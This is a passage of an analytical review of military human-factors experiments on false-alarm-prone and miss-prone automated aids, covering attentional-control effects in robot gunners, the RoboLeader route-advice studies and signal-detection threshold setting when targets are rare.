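The type of aid interacted with perceived attentional control (PAC) for enemies near the gunner, F(1, 16) = 7.36, and for the robot's targets, F(1, 16) = 4.80. In both cases, participants with low PAC did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those with high PAC did better with the miss-prone aid. The radio answers followed the same pattern, but the interaction was not statistically significant.

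Participants with low perceived attentional control (PAC) found about as many civilians with either aid, while those with high PAC found more with the miss-prone one. The Army report gives this interaction as F(1, 16) = 3.60 and calls it significant at the .05 level, but by the usual test it is not, because that requires an F of at least 4.49. The correct p-value is about .08. A one-sided test would lower it to about .04, but the report does not mention using one.

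The other two interactions have p-values of about .015 for enemies and .04 for the robot's targets. Chen and Terrence tested the same interaction on four measures of performance, which increases the risk that at least one would look significant by chance. The common Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below .0125, and none of the four meets it. The correction is strict when the measures are related, as they probably are here, so the result for enemies still counts as some evidence.

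### Following the aid, or trusting oneself

According to Chen and Terrence, people with low perceived attentional control (PAC) find it hard to do several tasks at once, so they rely on the aid. This reliance helps them detect enemies when the aid is false-alarm-prone, because following every alert leads the gunner to every enemy. It hurts detection when the aid is miss-prone, because the gunner keeps working with the robot while the aid misses eight out of ten enemies.

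One explanation is that people with high perceived attentional control (PAC) trust their ability to handle several tasks at once. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they would ignore some alerts, including true ones, and miss enemies the aid has found. With the miss-prone aid, they would keep searching the scene themselves and find enemies the aid has missed.

Chen and Terrence judge compliance against their earlier experiment with a perfect aid, in which participants detected over 80% of the enemies. The false-alarm-prone aid also gave an alert for every enemy, so a gunner who followed all its alerts should have done about as well. Chen and Terrence conclude that participants with low perceived attentional control (PAC) complied strongly, because they detected a similar share of the enemies, and that those with high PAC did not comply strongly.

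The perfect-aid experiment also supports the idea that people who find multitasking harder gain more from a good aid. In *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks*, Chen and Terrence (2008) report that, when aided, participants with low spatial ability did the robot task as well as those with high spatial ability. The gap between people with low and high perceived attentional control (PAC) also appeared to narrow.

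With the miss-prone aid, participants with low PAC found fewer enemies as the robot task became harder, from 60% while watching the video to 49% while examining images and 40% while steering. Those with high PAC found 62%, 60% and 64%. Chen and Terrence interpret the decline as growing over-reliance by people with low PAC, but note that the differences were not significant in a group of only 12.

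One result doesn't fit their account well. If participants with high PAC ignored alerts, they should have had more attention left for the robot, but they found fewer of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid. Chen and Terrence acknowledge that the reduced compliance did not help these participants with the robot task. These participants may have interrupted their work to check false alerts, as Dixon and colleagues' participants seem to have done with a gauge. In that case, the false alarms would have taken up their time without making them ignore the aid.

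Chen and Terrence also use the high-PAC results to support both the idea that compliance and reliance are independent and Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms do more harm overall. These two claims from earlier research are hard to reconcile, and the robot scores cannot show which is right because they combine the effects of interruptions and of constant watching.

### The missing difference in trust

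After the drives, participants rated the aid on 12 statements about trust, such as whether it was dependable. The ratings of participants with low and high PAC did not differ significantly. Chen and Terrence nevertheless conclude from the performance data that those with low PAC trusted the aid more.

Chen and Terrence try to reconcile the two by citing a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, in which operators used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise took manual control. Two people could then trust an aid equally but use it differently, because one is more confident of working without it. This is plausible, but Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence separately. Their closest measure was the PAC questionnaire, in which people judged their own abilities.

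The lack of a difference in trust is weak evidence, since each group had only 12 people. Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who studied 17 military aviators in a simulator, write that it remains unclear how closely people's stated trust matches their use of automation. In Chancey and Handley's flight experiment, the evidence favoured trust playing no role in the link between misses and reliance. If the same is true of the gunners, those with low PAC could over-rely on a miss-prone aid without trusting it any more than others do.

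### Eight groups from 24 people

The statistical evidence for the crossover is weaker than it appears from the F values, because the groups averaged only three people each. Chen and Terrence divided the 24 participants by aid, PAC and spatial ability, which made eight groups. The 16 in F(1, 16) is the number of participants minus the number of groups.

The researchers measured spatial ability with tests, including one in which participants compared drawings of rotated cubes. Participants with higher spatial ability detected more enemies, F(1, 16) = 6.31. Including spatial ability in the analysis was therefore reasonable, but the participants were spread very unevenly across the eight groups. An appendix to the Army report gives the results for each group, and the table below averages them over the three drives.

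| PAC | Spatial ability | Enemies found, false-alarm-prone aid | Enemies found, miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 66% (4 people) | 48% (2 people) |
| Low | High | 100% (1 person) | 50% (5 people) |
| High | Low | 38% (2 people) | 57% (4 people) |
| High | High | 69% (5 people) | 83% (1 person) |

Two of the eight groups contained a single person. One of these people found every enemy on all three drives with the false-alarm-prone aid.

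The size of the crossover depends on how one combines the groups. If every person counts equally, participants with low PAC found 73% of enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 50% with the miss-prone one, while those with high PAC did about equally well with both (60% and 62%, respectively).

If every group counts equally instead, the figures are 83% and 49% for low PAC and 53% and 70% for high PAC, which is a clear crossover. The published F values for spatial ability and for the interaction are consistent with this second method. The statement that participants with low PAC did about as well as people with a perfect aid is also consistent with it, because 83% is above the 80% mark and 73% is not. But half of the 83% comes from one person.

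There is good reason to give the groups equal weight. Among participants with high PAC, most of those using the false-alarm-prone aid had high spatial ability, which would have raised their scores, while most of those using the miss-prone aid had low spatial ability, which would have lowered theirs. The simple averages could therefore hide a real advantage of the miss-prone aid for people with high PAC. The crossover also appears separately in the low and high spatial ability groups, which supports it.

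However, a correction for spatial ability is only as reliable as its smallest groups, and two of these had just one person each. Without those two people, the simple averages become 66% and 50% for low PAC, and 60% and 57% for high PAC, so the false-alarm-prone aid does better at both levels of PAC.

The published F values imply how much people varied, so each half of the crossover can also be tested separately. With the groups weighted equally, the false-alarm-prone aid had a 34-percentage-point advantage for people with low PAC (p ≈ .02), and the miss-prone aid had a 17-point advantage for people with high PAC (p ≈ .23). For enemy detection, this is moderate evidence that people with low PAC did worse with the miss-prone aid, but little evidence that people with high PAC did better with it.

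The robot results come from the same 24 people, so they do not independently confirm the pattern. If a few unusually capable students happened to have low PAC and the false-alarm-prone aid, their high scores could have produced a similar pattern on several tasks.

### Over-reliance, or too little help?

If people with low perceived attentional control (PAC) do worse with a miss-prone aid, the reason may be that it gave them far less help, rather than that they relied on it too much. The aid pointed to only two enemies out of ten, so someone who struggles to search the scene while operating a robot would find fewer enemies with it, even if they never took the lack of a cue to mean that no enemy was there.

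In the first experiment in the series, reported in Joyner's *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (2006), gunners had no aid. Twenty students searched for ten enemies and ten civilians while doing the same three kinds of robot task. The table compares the share of all 20 figures they found with the corresponding averages from the later experiment.

| Robot task | No aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
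|---|---|---|---|
| Watch video | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Examine images | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Steer | 47% | 48% | 46% |

The miss-prone group's results nearly matched those of unaided gunners. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid found more enemies and fewer civilians than the miss-prone group, but their total was no higher than that of unaided gunners. The two experiments used different students, and Joyner's participants also had to fire at distant targets on command, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. We also cannot tell from her totals whether either aid helped gunners find more enemies, but the totals do suggest that the miss-prone group searched much as unaided gunners would.

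Participants with low PAC did not rely completely on the miss-prone aid. If they had attended only to its alerts, they would have found at most two of the ten enemies. They found five on average, including at least three that the aid had missed.

The case for over-reliance is stronger when these participants were steering the robot. They found only four of the ten enemies. If they responded to both true alerts, they found two of the other eight, or 25%, whereas Joyner's unaided participants found 47% of all figures while steering. Low PAC alone does not obviously explain such poor performance, because Joyner found no correlation between PAC and gunnery. But the 25% is based on only seven people, and the comparison is between enemies and a mixture of enemies and civilians.

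A more direct test would score the enemies that the aid pointed out separately from those it missed. Participants who over-rely on the aid should detect fewer of the enemies it misses than a group with no aid, but still respond quickly and often to true alerts. Chen and Terrence combined the two kinds of enemy in their scores. They also did not track where participants looked, so they had to infer attention to the gunnery screen from how well participants detected civilians.

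The low scores of high-PAC participants who used the false-alarm-prone aid also have more than one possible explanation. The aid pointed to every enemy, yet they missed about four in ten. They may have dismissed the alerts, or they may have looked too late because the gunner's vehicle kept moving. The drone pilots who delayed checking their gauges would have had a similar problem if the signs of a fault had disappeared after a few seconds.

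### What the questionnaire measures

Chen and Terrence measured perceived attentional control (PAC) with the Attentional Control Scale, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Derryberry and Reed on anxiety and attention. The version they printed has 20 statements, and people mark how often each applies to them, from "almost never" to "always". Some are about focusing, such as being able to concentrate when there is music in the room. Others are about shifting or dividing attention, such as "It is easy for me to alternate between two different tasks."

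The scale has good internal consistency (α = .88), meaning that people who rate themselves highly on some statements tend to do so on the others. This does not show that their self-ratings are accurate, but Derryberry and Reed provided some evidence that they are. Chen and Terrence report that high scorers were better at resisting interference in a spatial task similar to the Stroop test, in which a person must ignore misleading information to answer correctly.

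A gunner has to resist interference, but also notice an alert while working on something else, turn to another screen and then return to the robot. Being good at concentrating might even be a disadvantage. One statement that counts towards a high attentional control score describes concentrating so hard that one becomes unaware of what is happening in the room. A gunner who concentrates this hard might fail to react to a vibration at the waist because they are absorbed in the robot's video, rather than out of distrust or self-confidence. Comparing responses to the statements about focusing with responses to those about shifting attention could help test this explanation.

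Joyner's results give only limited support to the idea that PAC predicts multitasking. She expected people with higher PAC scores to perform better, but the scores did not correlate with gunnery. They did correlate with correct radio answers while steering the robot (r = .48), and people with higher scores rated their workload lower while steering (r = −.52). When Joyner divided the participants into high and low groups, however, the difference in radio answers was not significant. Chen and Terrence describe the relationship between PAC and multitasking in their earlier experiments as positive but somewhat weak.

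The workload result could mean that people with high PAC find multitasking easier, or only that people who rate themselves as capable on one questionnaire also report less strain on another. Which reading is right matters for explaining the crossover. If PAC reflects actual control of attention, training or a simpler robot task might help operators with low scores. If it mainly reflects confidence, showing operators how well they perform with and without the aid might be more useful.

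Dividing people into halves also discards much of the information in their scores. In Joyner's sample, the median was 61, so someone who scored 60 counted as low and someone who scored 61 as high. If each of the 20 statements is scored from one to four, the maximum is 80, and many people in the "low" group may have rated themselves as fairly good at controlling their attention. An analysis using the full range of scores could show whether one aid's advantage over the other changes gradually as PAC rises, and would depend less on the exact scores of a few people near the median.

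Chen and Terrence recommend that future studies also measure how well people actually switch attention, for example with a computer test that combines several tasks. They list personnel selection among the possible uses of their findings. But a questionnaire would be a poor way to select gunners, because an applicant who wanted the job could claim to concentrate well. Testing candidates on the gunnery and robot tasks, with the aid they would use, would measure the relevant skill directly.

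### Spatial ability and a different sample

Spatial ability may predict performance on these tasks more dependably than attentional control does, although it does not determine which error hurts more. Chen reviewed the three gunner experiments in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (2011) and concluded that spatial ability consistently predicted how well participants found targets. It also predicted which alerts they preferred. In the experiment with faulty aids, people with higher spatial ability tended to prefer the vibrations, and those with lower ability the red dots (r = .51).

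This preference complicates the comparison between high and low PAC. A person who relies on the dots has to look at the gunnery screen to notice an alert, but someone who relies on the vibrations can keep watching the robot. Because spatial ability and PAC were related in opposite directions in the two aid groups, some of the apparent effect of PAC could come from whether people relied on the dots or the vibrations. Chen and Terrence accounted for a general effect of spatial ability, but with groups of one or two people, they could not reliably estimate how it combines with PAC and the type of aid.

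Chen's review also concludes that attentional control affected how people used unreliable automation. Only the last of the three experiments included an unreliable aid, so this conclusion restates the 2008 result and does not replicate it. The crossover alone also cannot explain why the earlier drone and gauge studies disagreed. Their participants would also have had to differ in PAC, and the studies differed in many other ways, including how hard it was to check the aid. Later experiments can test whether the crossover recurs with new participants. One is *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, in which operators managed four robots with an assistant prone to either false alarms or misses.

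## Do the findings hold when one person supervises several vehicles?

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* tested faulty advice on people who each supervised four ground robots. The advice came from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended new routes as the mission developed. The fullest account is a 2012 paper by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). Chen, Barnes and Kenny give a shorter account in an Army report, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. All three appear to describe the same experiment, so they count as one test of the crossover.

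Forty people from the Orlando area took part, ten in each of four groups. In each of two half-hour scenarios, they looked for ten armed insurgents in the robots' video feeds, which they had to enlarge one at a time. Both scenarios also included about 600 civilians, and one added another 600 friendly soldiers, who were armed too. Participants also reset any of four gauges that went out of range and typed answers to radio questions every 30 seconds.

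Rerouting the robots was the only task RoboLeader automated. Operators searched for insurgents at the same time, without an aid to point them out.

### False alarms and misses about a route

Sometimes a robot needed a new route to avoid a hostile area or visit a high-priority one. A red or blue square on the map marked each such event. If RoboLeader recommended a route, the participant could accept it with a click or change it.

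A false alarm was a recommendation to reroute a robot when nothing had happened. No square appeared on the map, so participants could see the error at a glance. A participant who accepted the advice anyway would send the robot on a needless detour.

In a miss, a square appeared but RoboLeader recommended nothing. The participant had to notice the square and draw a new route by hand, or the robot would stay on the old one. A glance was not enough to find a miss, because nothing prompted the participant to look and the new square could be anywhere on the map.

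| RoboLeader version | Events needing a new route | Correct recommendations | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, 60% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 56% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone, 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% | 100% |
| Miss-prone, 60% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 56% |
| Miss-prone, 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 83% |

The reliability labels match the miss-prone versions only if each scenario also included ten occasions when RoboLeader correctly gave no alert. The NPVs in the last two rows assume this.

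The comparison is uneven because participants with a miss-prone version had twice as many events to deal with. At 60% reliability they had to draw eight routes themselves, while those with a false-alarm-prone version never had to draw any.

### Fewer insurgents found, but a better grasp of the map

The table gives the average for each type of error and the range of the four averages it combines (two reliability levels, each with and without friendly soldiers). Partial η² measures effect size as the share of variation in scores associated with the type of error, after setting aside variation explained by the other factors.

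| Measure | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route editing score | 97% (95–98%) | 71% (65–76%) | .82 |
| Insurgents found | 84% (72–96%) | 59% (52–73%) | .57 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 20% (16–26%) | 35% (30–40%) | .20 |

The largest effect, on route editing, is also the hardest to interpret. Chen and Barnes describe the score in one place as the percentage correct and in another as the percentage of routes that participants edited. Two of the false-alarm-prone averages are 95.6% and 97.8%. Ten people can produce those averages if each score is out of nine, the number of recommendations at 60% reliability, but not if it is out of five, the number of real events. The score therefore seems to include responses to the false recommendations. Participants may have accepted the true recommendations and rejected the false ones, or accepted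 nearly all of them, including needless detours. Either way, they ignored few true recommendations, so this experiment shows no sign of that kind of cry-wolf effect.

When the miss-prone RoboLeader was 60% reliable, participants dealt with about 66% of the events, although it had announced only 20%. They must have found more than half of the unannounced events on their own. At 90% reliability, they dealt with 76%, less than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation and never looking at the map. Participants evidently left some correct recommendations unused, even though this version never gave a false one.

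The difference in insurgents found fits the earlier drone studies, in which pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges more and at the search image less. Here the map drew participants' attention instead. Chen and Barnes considered a simpler explanation, that drawing routes by hand took up the time. They rejected it because participants who drew eight routes found about as many insurgents as those who drew two. With ten people per group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the argument is reasonable.

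The number of alerts does not explain the difference either. The 90% miss-prone version gave eight recommendations and the 60% false-alarm-prone version gave nine, yet no miss-prone average for insurgents was above 73%, and only one false-alarm-prone average was below 80%. The number of real events remains a possible cause, since even the better miss-prone version had ten rather than five.

Participants with a miss-prone version found fewer insurgents than those with a false-alarm-prone version, but they had better situation awareness. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank and participants had to answer a question such as which robot was closest to a given area. Those with a miss-prone version got about 1.7 of the five right on average, and those with a false-alarm-prone version got one. Chen and Barnes infer that the miss-prone groups looked at the map more often, though they did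 not track anyone's eyes.

Participants found more insurgents with the false-alarm-prone versions of RoboLeader than with the miss-prone ones. The experiment had no group without RoboLeader, so it doesn't show whether either type was better than no advice. Participants also found fewer insurgents when friendly soldiers were present (partial η² = .26).

### The crossover did not recur

Only half of the crossover seen in gunners reappeared with RoboLeader. As before, people with low perceived attentional control (PAC) did worse with a miss-prone aid than people with high PAC.

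When Chen and Barnes analysed all five performance measures together, high-PAC participants outperformed low-PAC participants with the miss-prone versions, F(5, 14) = 4.50, p = .012, but the two groups did not differ significantly with the false-alarm-prone versions. A crossover would require high-PAC participants to perform worse with the false-alarm-prone versions than with the miss-prone ones, and they showed no sign of this. They scored clearly higher on route editing with the false-alarm-prone versions, as everyone did.

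Even the half that recurred calls for some caution, because Chen and Barnes tested the two types of error separately, and a significant gap in one test but not in the other does not establish that the gaps differ. Route scores with the false-alarm-prone versions were also so close to 100% that high-PAC participants had little room to do better. The route-editing gap with the miss-prone versions came mainly from the version with 60% reliability, where high-PAC participants dealt with 73% of events and low-PAC participants with 60%. At 90% reliability, both groups dealt with 76%.

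Chen and Barnes suggest that high-PAC participants coped with false alarms this time because alerts were easier to check. The gunners had to turn from one monitor to another to check an alert, while RoboLeader's users had everything on one screen and only needed to look for a square. If they are right, the harm that false alarms did to high-PAC gunners depended at least as much on the layout of the crew station as on the gunners. But this is a guess made after the fact, and the original evidence for that harm was weak enough that chance could explain the difference between the experiments.

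Chen and Barnes suggest both that low-PAC participants relied too much on the aid to save effort and that they were worse at noticing changes on a busy screen. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and the second fits the results better. People who save effort on one task should do better on another, but the low-PAC participants did worse on all tasks with the miss-prone versions. They also found at least half of the events that the 60% version missed, so they were not simply waiting for the aid's advice. Their overall trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of high-PAC participants.

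Chen and colleagues report that perceived attentional control (PAC) affected the radio and gauge tasks, which participants were most likely to neglect, more than target detection and route editing. Participants with high PAC reset the gauges faster, particularly when RoboLeader was less reliable. The paper's statistics for this effect are inconsistent (an F of 84.7 would give a partial η² of .71, not the printed .31), but the effect is large by either value. PAC's effect on the radio questions depended on whether friendly soldiers were present (p = .026).

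Spatial ability again predicted performance on the main tasks. With the miss-prone version at 60% reliability, participants with high spatial ability handled 74% of events, while those with low spatial ability handled 56%. This gap was slightly wider than the one for PAC.

A later RoboLeader experiment is further evidence against the idea that low-PAC operators gain most from an aid. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people managed a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and their own crewed vehicle while watching for threats on all sides. The researchers varied how much of the work RoboLeader did, not the type of error it made. RoboLeader either gave no help, kept the vehicles the right distance apart, or did that and also recommended routes. Only high-PAC participants benefited as RoboLeader did more.

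### From four robots to eight

Chen and Barnes used only four robots when they introduced errors, so their results cannot show whether the effects of false alarms or those of misses worsen faster as a team grows. In their preceding experiment, 30 people supervised four robots in one scenario and eight in another. Half of the participants had the help of RoboLeader, which made no errors, and the other half worked without it. Each scenario contained 10 insurgents and 10 roadside bombs as targets.

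| Measure | Four robots, no RoboLeader | Eight robots, no RoboLeader | Four robots, perfect RoboLeader | Eight robots, perfect RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 75% | 61% | 77% | 63% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 46% | 27% | 49% | 24% |

Participants found about three fewer targets out of 20 when they had twice as many cameras. Perfect route advice shortened the missions from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes but had no detectable effect on the search. Participants who supervised eight robots through one agent still had to watch eight videos.

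An operator supervising more robots faces more frequent false alarms, even if each robot's aid is no worse. At its high threshold, the invented sensor from earlier raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes. If every robot carries one, the sensors err independently and all the scenes are empty, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% with one robot, 19% with four and 34% with eight.

Misses become harder to catch with more robots because the operator has less time for each robot's raw data. Unlike a false alarm, a miss also gives the operator no cue about which video to check. Suppose an operator looks at each video for five seconds in turn, and an enemy soldier whom the aid has missed is in view for ten seconds. With four robots, the operator returns to each video every 20 seconds and has a 75% chance of looking at the right one while the soldier is visible. With eight robots, the chance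 falls to 38%.

Switching between robots also slows operators. Wright and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that operators respond more slowly as the team of robots grows, especially when they switch tasks, such as from finding targets to managing the spacing of vehicles. Heavy automation may add to the delay, because an operator who has not been following a vehicle must first work out what it has been doing. A false alarm from a neglected robot could therefore take longer to dismiss than it would if the operator supervised only that robot.

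### When several alarms sound at once

An operator with several robots may also have to decide which alarm to deal with first. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested two ways of presenting robot-failure alarms during a foraging task. One display showed all current alarms, while the other showed one at a time, starting with the failure that was quickest to fix. The alarms were either 90% or 50% reliable.

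Participants performed equally well with both displays, so software can choose the order without hurting performance. With the more reliable alarms, they fixed more failures and turned to new ones sooner, but they also reported a higher workload, which Chien and colleagues link to more frequent alerts. If the more reliable aid alerted more often, the less reliable one was probably missing failures. However, comparing the two reliability levels does not separate the effect of misses from that of false alarms.

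A common way to plan how many robots one person can manage uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can be left for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime. False alarms add to interaction time because the operator has to check them, while an aid that misses events makes it unsafe to leave a robot alone for the full 60 seconds.

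Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, warn that such figures help only when the demands on the operator are predictable, which they seldom are in combat. They favour putting agents like RoboLeader between the operator and the robots, in several layers if necessary. The operator then has fewer sources of advice to judge, but each recommendation may rest on reports from several machines and take longer to verify. They also describe later convoy experiments in which short written explanations of RoboLeader's reasoning reduced misuse of its advice, while unnecessary information hurt performance.

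## Where should the threshold be set when real targets are rare?

In many laboratory experiments, about half of the events contain a target or fault, because researchers need enough of them to measure responses in a session of an hour or two. Outside the laboratory, most scenes a sensor examines contain no target. When targets are rare, a larger share of an aid's alerts are false, and signal detection theory provides a formula for how far to raise the threshold.

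### The best threshold for an aid working alone

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and on what each correct or wrong decision is worth, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the formula, which in terms of values and costs is:

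β = ((1 − p) / p) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, and β is a ratio of likelihoods. If β is 4, the aid should alert only when a score is at least four times as likely in a scene with a target as in an empty one.

The formula follows from comparing an alert with silence. If the scene contains a target, an alert is better than silence by the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss. If the scene is empty, an alert is worse by the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a scene contains a target, given its score, are p / (1 − p) multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. An alert is the better choice when those odds, multiplied by the first sum, exceed the second.

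If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the threshold itself is:

Threshold = d′ / 2 + ln(β) / d′

The table applies this to the invented sensor, which has a d′ of 1.64. A false alarm has a penalty of 1, and correct decisions have a value of 0.

| Targets in 1,000 scenes | Cost of a miss | β | Best threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 183 | 17 | 318 | 37% |
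| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.21 | 33 | 17 | 107 | 24% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 2.22 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 18% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 8 | 2 | 206 | 4% |

When only ten scenes in 1,000 contain a target and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the sensor misses seven of the ten targets at the best threshold. A lower threshold would add more than ten false alarms for each extra target found. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is lower, and the sensor finds eight of the ten targets but raises about 200 false alarms. So rare targets alone do not justify a high threshold, and someone also has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed soldier.

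Software that estimates the probability of a target can use a simpler rule. It should alert when that probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss, which is 9% when a miss is ten times as harmful. This cut-off does not change as targets become rarer, provided the software's probabilities take the new base rate into account. In a breast cancer screening example from Swets and colleagues, a cut-off of 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering it to 2% finds 95 cancers but wrongly flags 50 healthy women.

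### Two laboratory aids with rare targets

The two faulty aids in the hard-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues show how much the base rate matters. The false-alarm-prone aid alerted to every fault and to 80% of the safe trials (H = 1, F = .8). The miss-prone aid alerted to 20% of the faults and never to a safe trial (H = .2, F = 0). The table shows what would happen over 1,000 events if these rates stayed the same and only 50 of the events contained a target.

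| Aid | Targets | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 500 | 500 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 56% | 100% | 60% |
| False-alarm-prone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 760 | 190 | 6% | 100% | 24% |
| Miss-prone | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 56% | 60% |
| Miss-prone | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 950 | 100% | 96% | 96% |

When targets become rare, the false-alarm-prone aid's reliability falls from 60% to 24% and the miss-prone aid's rises from 60% to 96%, although neither aid's ability to tell targets from non-targets has changed. The miss-prone aid still overlooks four targets in five, and its 96% is barely better than the 95% it would score if it were switched off. A single reliability figure is therefore not enough to judge which aid is better.

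The threshold can be set by weighing how bad a miss is against how bad a false alarm is. The false-alarm-prone aid makes 760 more false alarms but 40 fewer misses than the miss-prone aid, so it is better only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, with equal numbers of faults and safe trials, it was better whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm.

A real aid's rates may change outside the laboratory. Botzer and colleagues point out that H and F are stable only while the detector, the targets and the background remain the same. An aid might raise fewer false alarms over open desert than it did in tests, and more in a town full of vehicles.

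### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review used this same single figure and estimated that an aid is worse than none below about 70% reliability. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe in *Separation Management* how the review reached the 70% estimate. It drew on 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, which by Rein and colleagues' count came from 16 studies, not 22. The review normally scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

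Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their crossing point was 65%, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

Only two of the 12 studies, the Illinois group's early drone experiments and its hard-gauge experiment, contained any comparison in which people did worse with an aid. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate. In both, participants were doing several tasks at once, so the 70% figure may describe busy operators who can read a gauge well without help.

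A much worse aid may still help someone whose only task is a hard search. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes, which Rein and colleagues include, an aid that was 75% reliable raised performance by at least one standard deviation, although only 23% of its alerts were true. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson's military target detector, which helped at 60% reliability, is another exception.

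Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum PPV, which would be more useful when targets are rare. They found no reliable relationship between how much an aid helped and either its PPV (r = .18, p = .34) or its hit rate. Aids with higher false-alarm rates seemed to help less, but this trend reversed when they removed four influential comparisons.

Software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead met or missed the minimum reliability depending on which harmless encounters were counted. Engineers had tested it on pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. When the harmless pairs were counted as correct rejections, the software's reliability was above 72%, the top of the confidence interval for the minimum. When no correct rejections were counted, its reliability was below 39%, the bottom of that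 interval. A drone's target detector poses the same problem, because nobody can say how many separate correct rejections an hour of empty road contains.

### Precision, recall and nearly perfect aids

Developers of machine-learning systems usually report precision (PPV) and recall (the hit rate). Precision depends on the share of test images that contain a target. Suppose a detector has 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set in which half of the images contain a target. It therefore alerts to 10% of the empty images. If targets appear in 5% of the images in the field, its precision drops to 32%. If they appear in one image in 1,000, it drops to about 1%. To keep 90% precision at that base rate, the detector could alert to only about one empty image in 10,000.

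A precision figure for a military system means little without the test's base rate and threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) found that papers at major machine learning conferences strongly prefer measures tied to a fixed threshold or to a fixed number of top-ranked cases. It argues for measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Such a measure can reflect a range of thresholds, which is useful to a buyer who does not yet know how harmful a miss will be.

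When targets are rare, an aid can be highly reliable and still give mostly false alerts. In a detection experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, one aid was 95% reliable, but it caught only 40% of the targets, and 40% of its alerts were true. These rates imply that about one event in 20 contained a target. By Rein and colleagues' calculation, the aid still improved performance by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The gain was 0.7 to 0.9 with an aid that was 98% reliable, caught 80% of the targets, and gave alerts that were true 80% of the time.

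Only three of the 12 studies in their analysis tested an aid that was at least 95% reliable, and in all three the participants had no other task. Although these three studies show that very reliable aids help people detect things, they cannot show whether a rare miss does more harm than a rare false alarm to someone who is also steering a robot.

A simulated search for sea mines comes closer to military target recognition, though with a much less reliable aid. Fifty students judged sonar images with scripted advice from software and a supposed human colleague. The software was wrong in about 31% of the trials. Most of its errors were false alarms for half of the students and misses for the other half. Trust in the software fell by about the same amount in both groups over the session. But the students' self-confidence grew only with the miss-prone software, and those students also trusted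 their colleague more (p = .049). Perhaps finding mines that the software had missed raised their opinion of their own skill. The students received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, so they could not be sure which alerts were false.

### What happens when the operator reacts

The formula assumes that the aid alone makes the decision, so it counts every alert about a real target as a hit. But an operator may ignore the alert or respond too late, and the threshold affects how often that happens. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

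With the invented sensor, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of real targets the operator acts on. Suppose 50 scenes in 1,000 contain a target. At its low threshold, the sensor finds about 48 of them but also raises 475 false alarms, for a PPV of 9%. At its high threshold, it finds 25 and raises about 48 false alarms, for a PPV of 34%. Now suppose the operator cannot check alerts and matches probabilities, responding to 9% of alerts at the low threshold and 34% at the high one. The operator would act on about four real targets at the low threshold and about nine at the high one, even though the sensor misses half of the targets at the high threshold.

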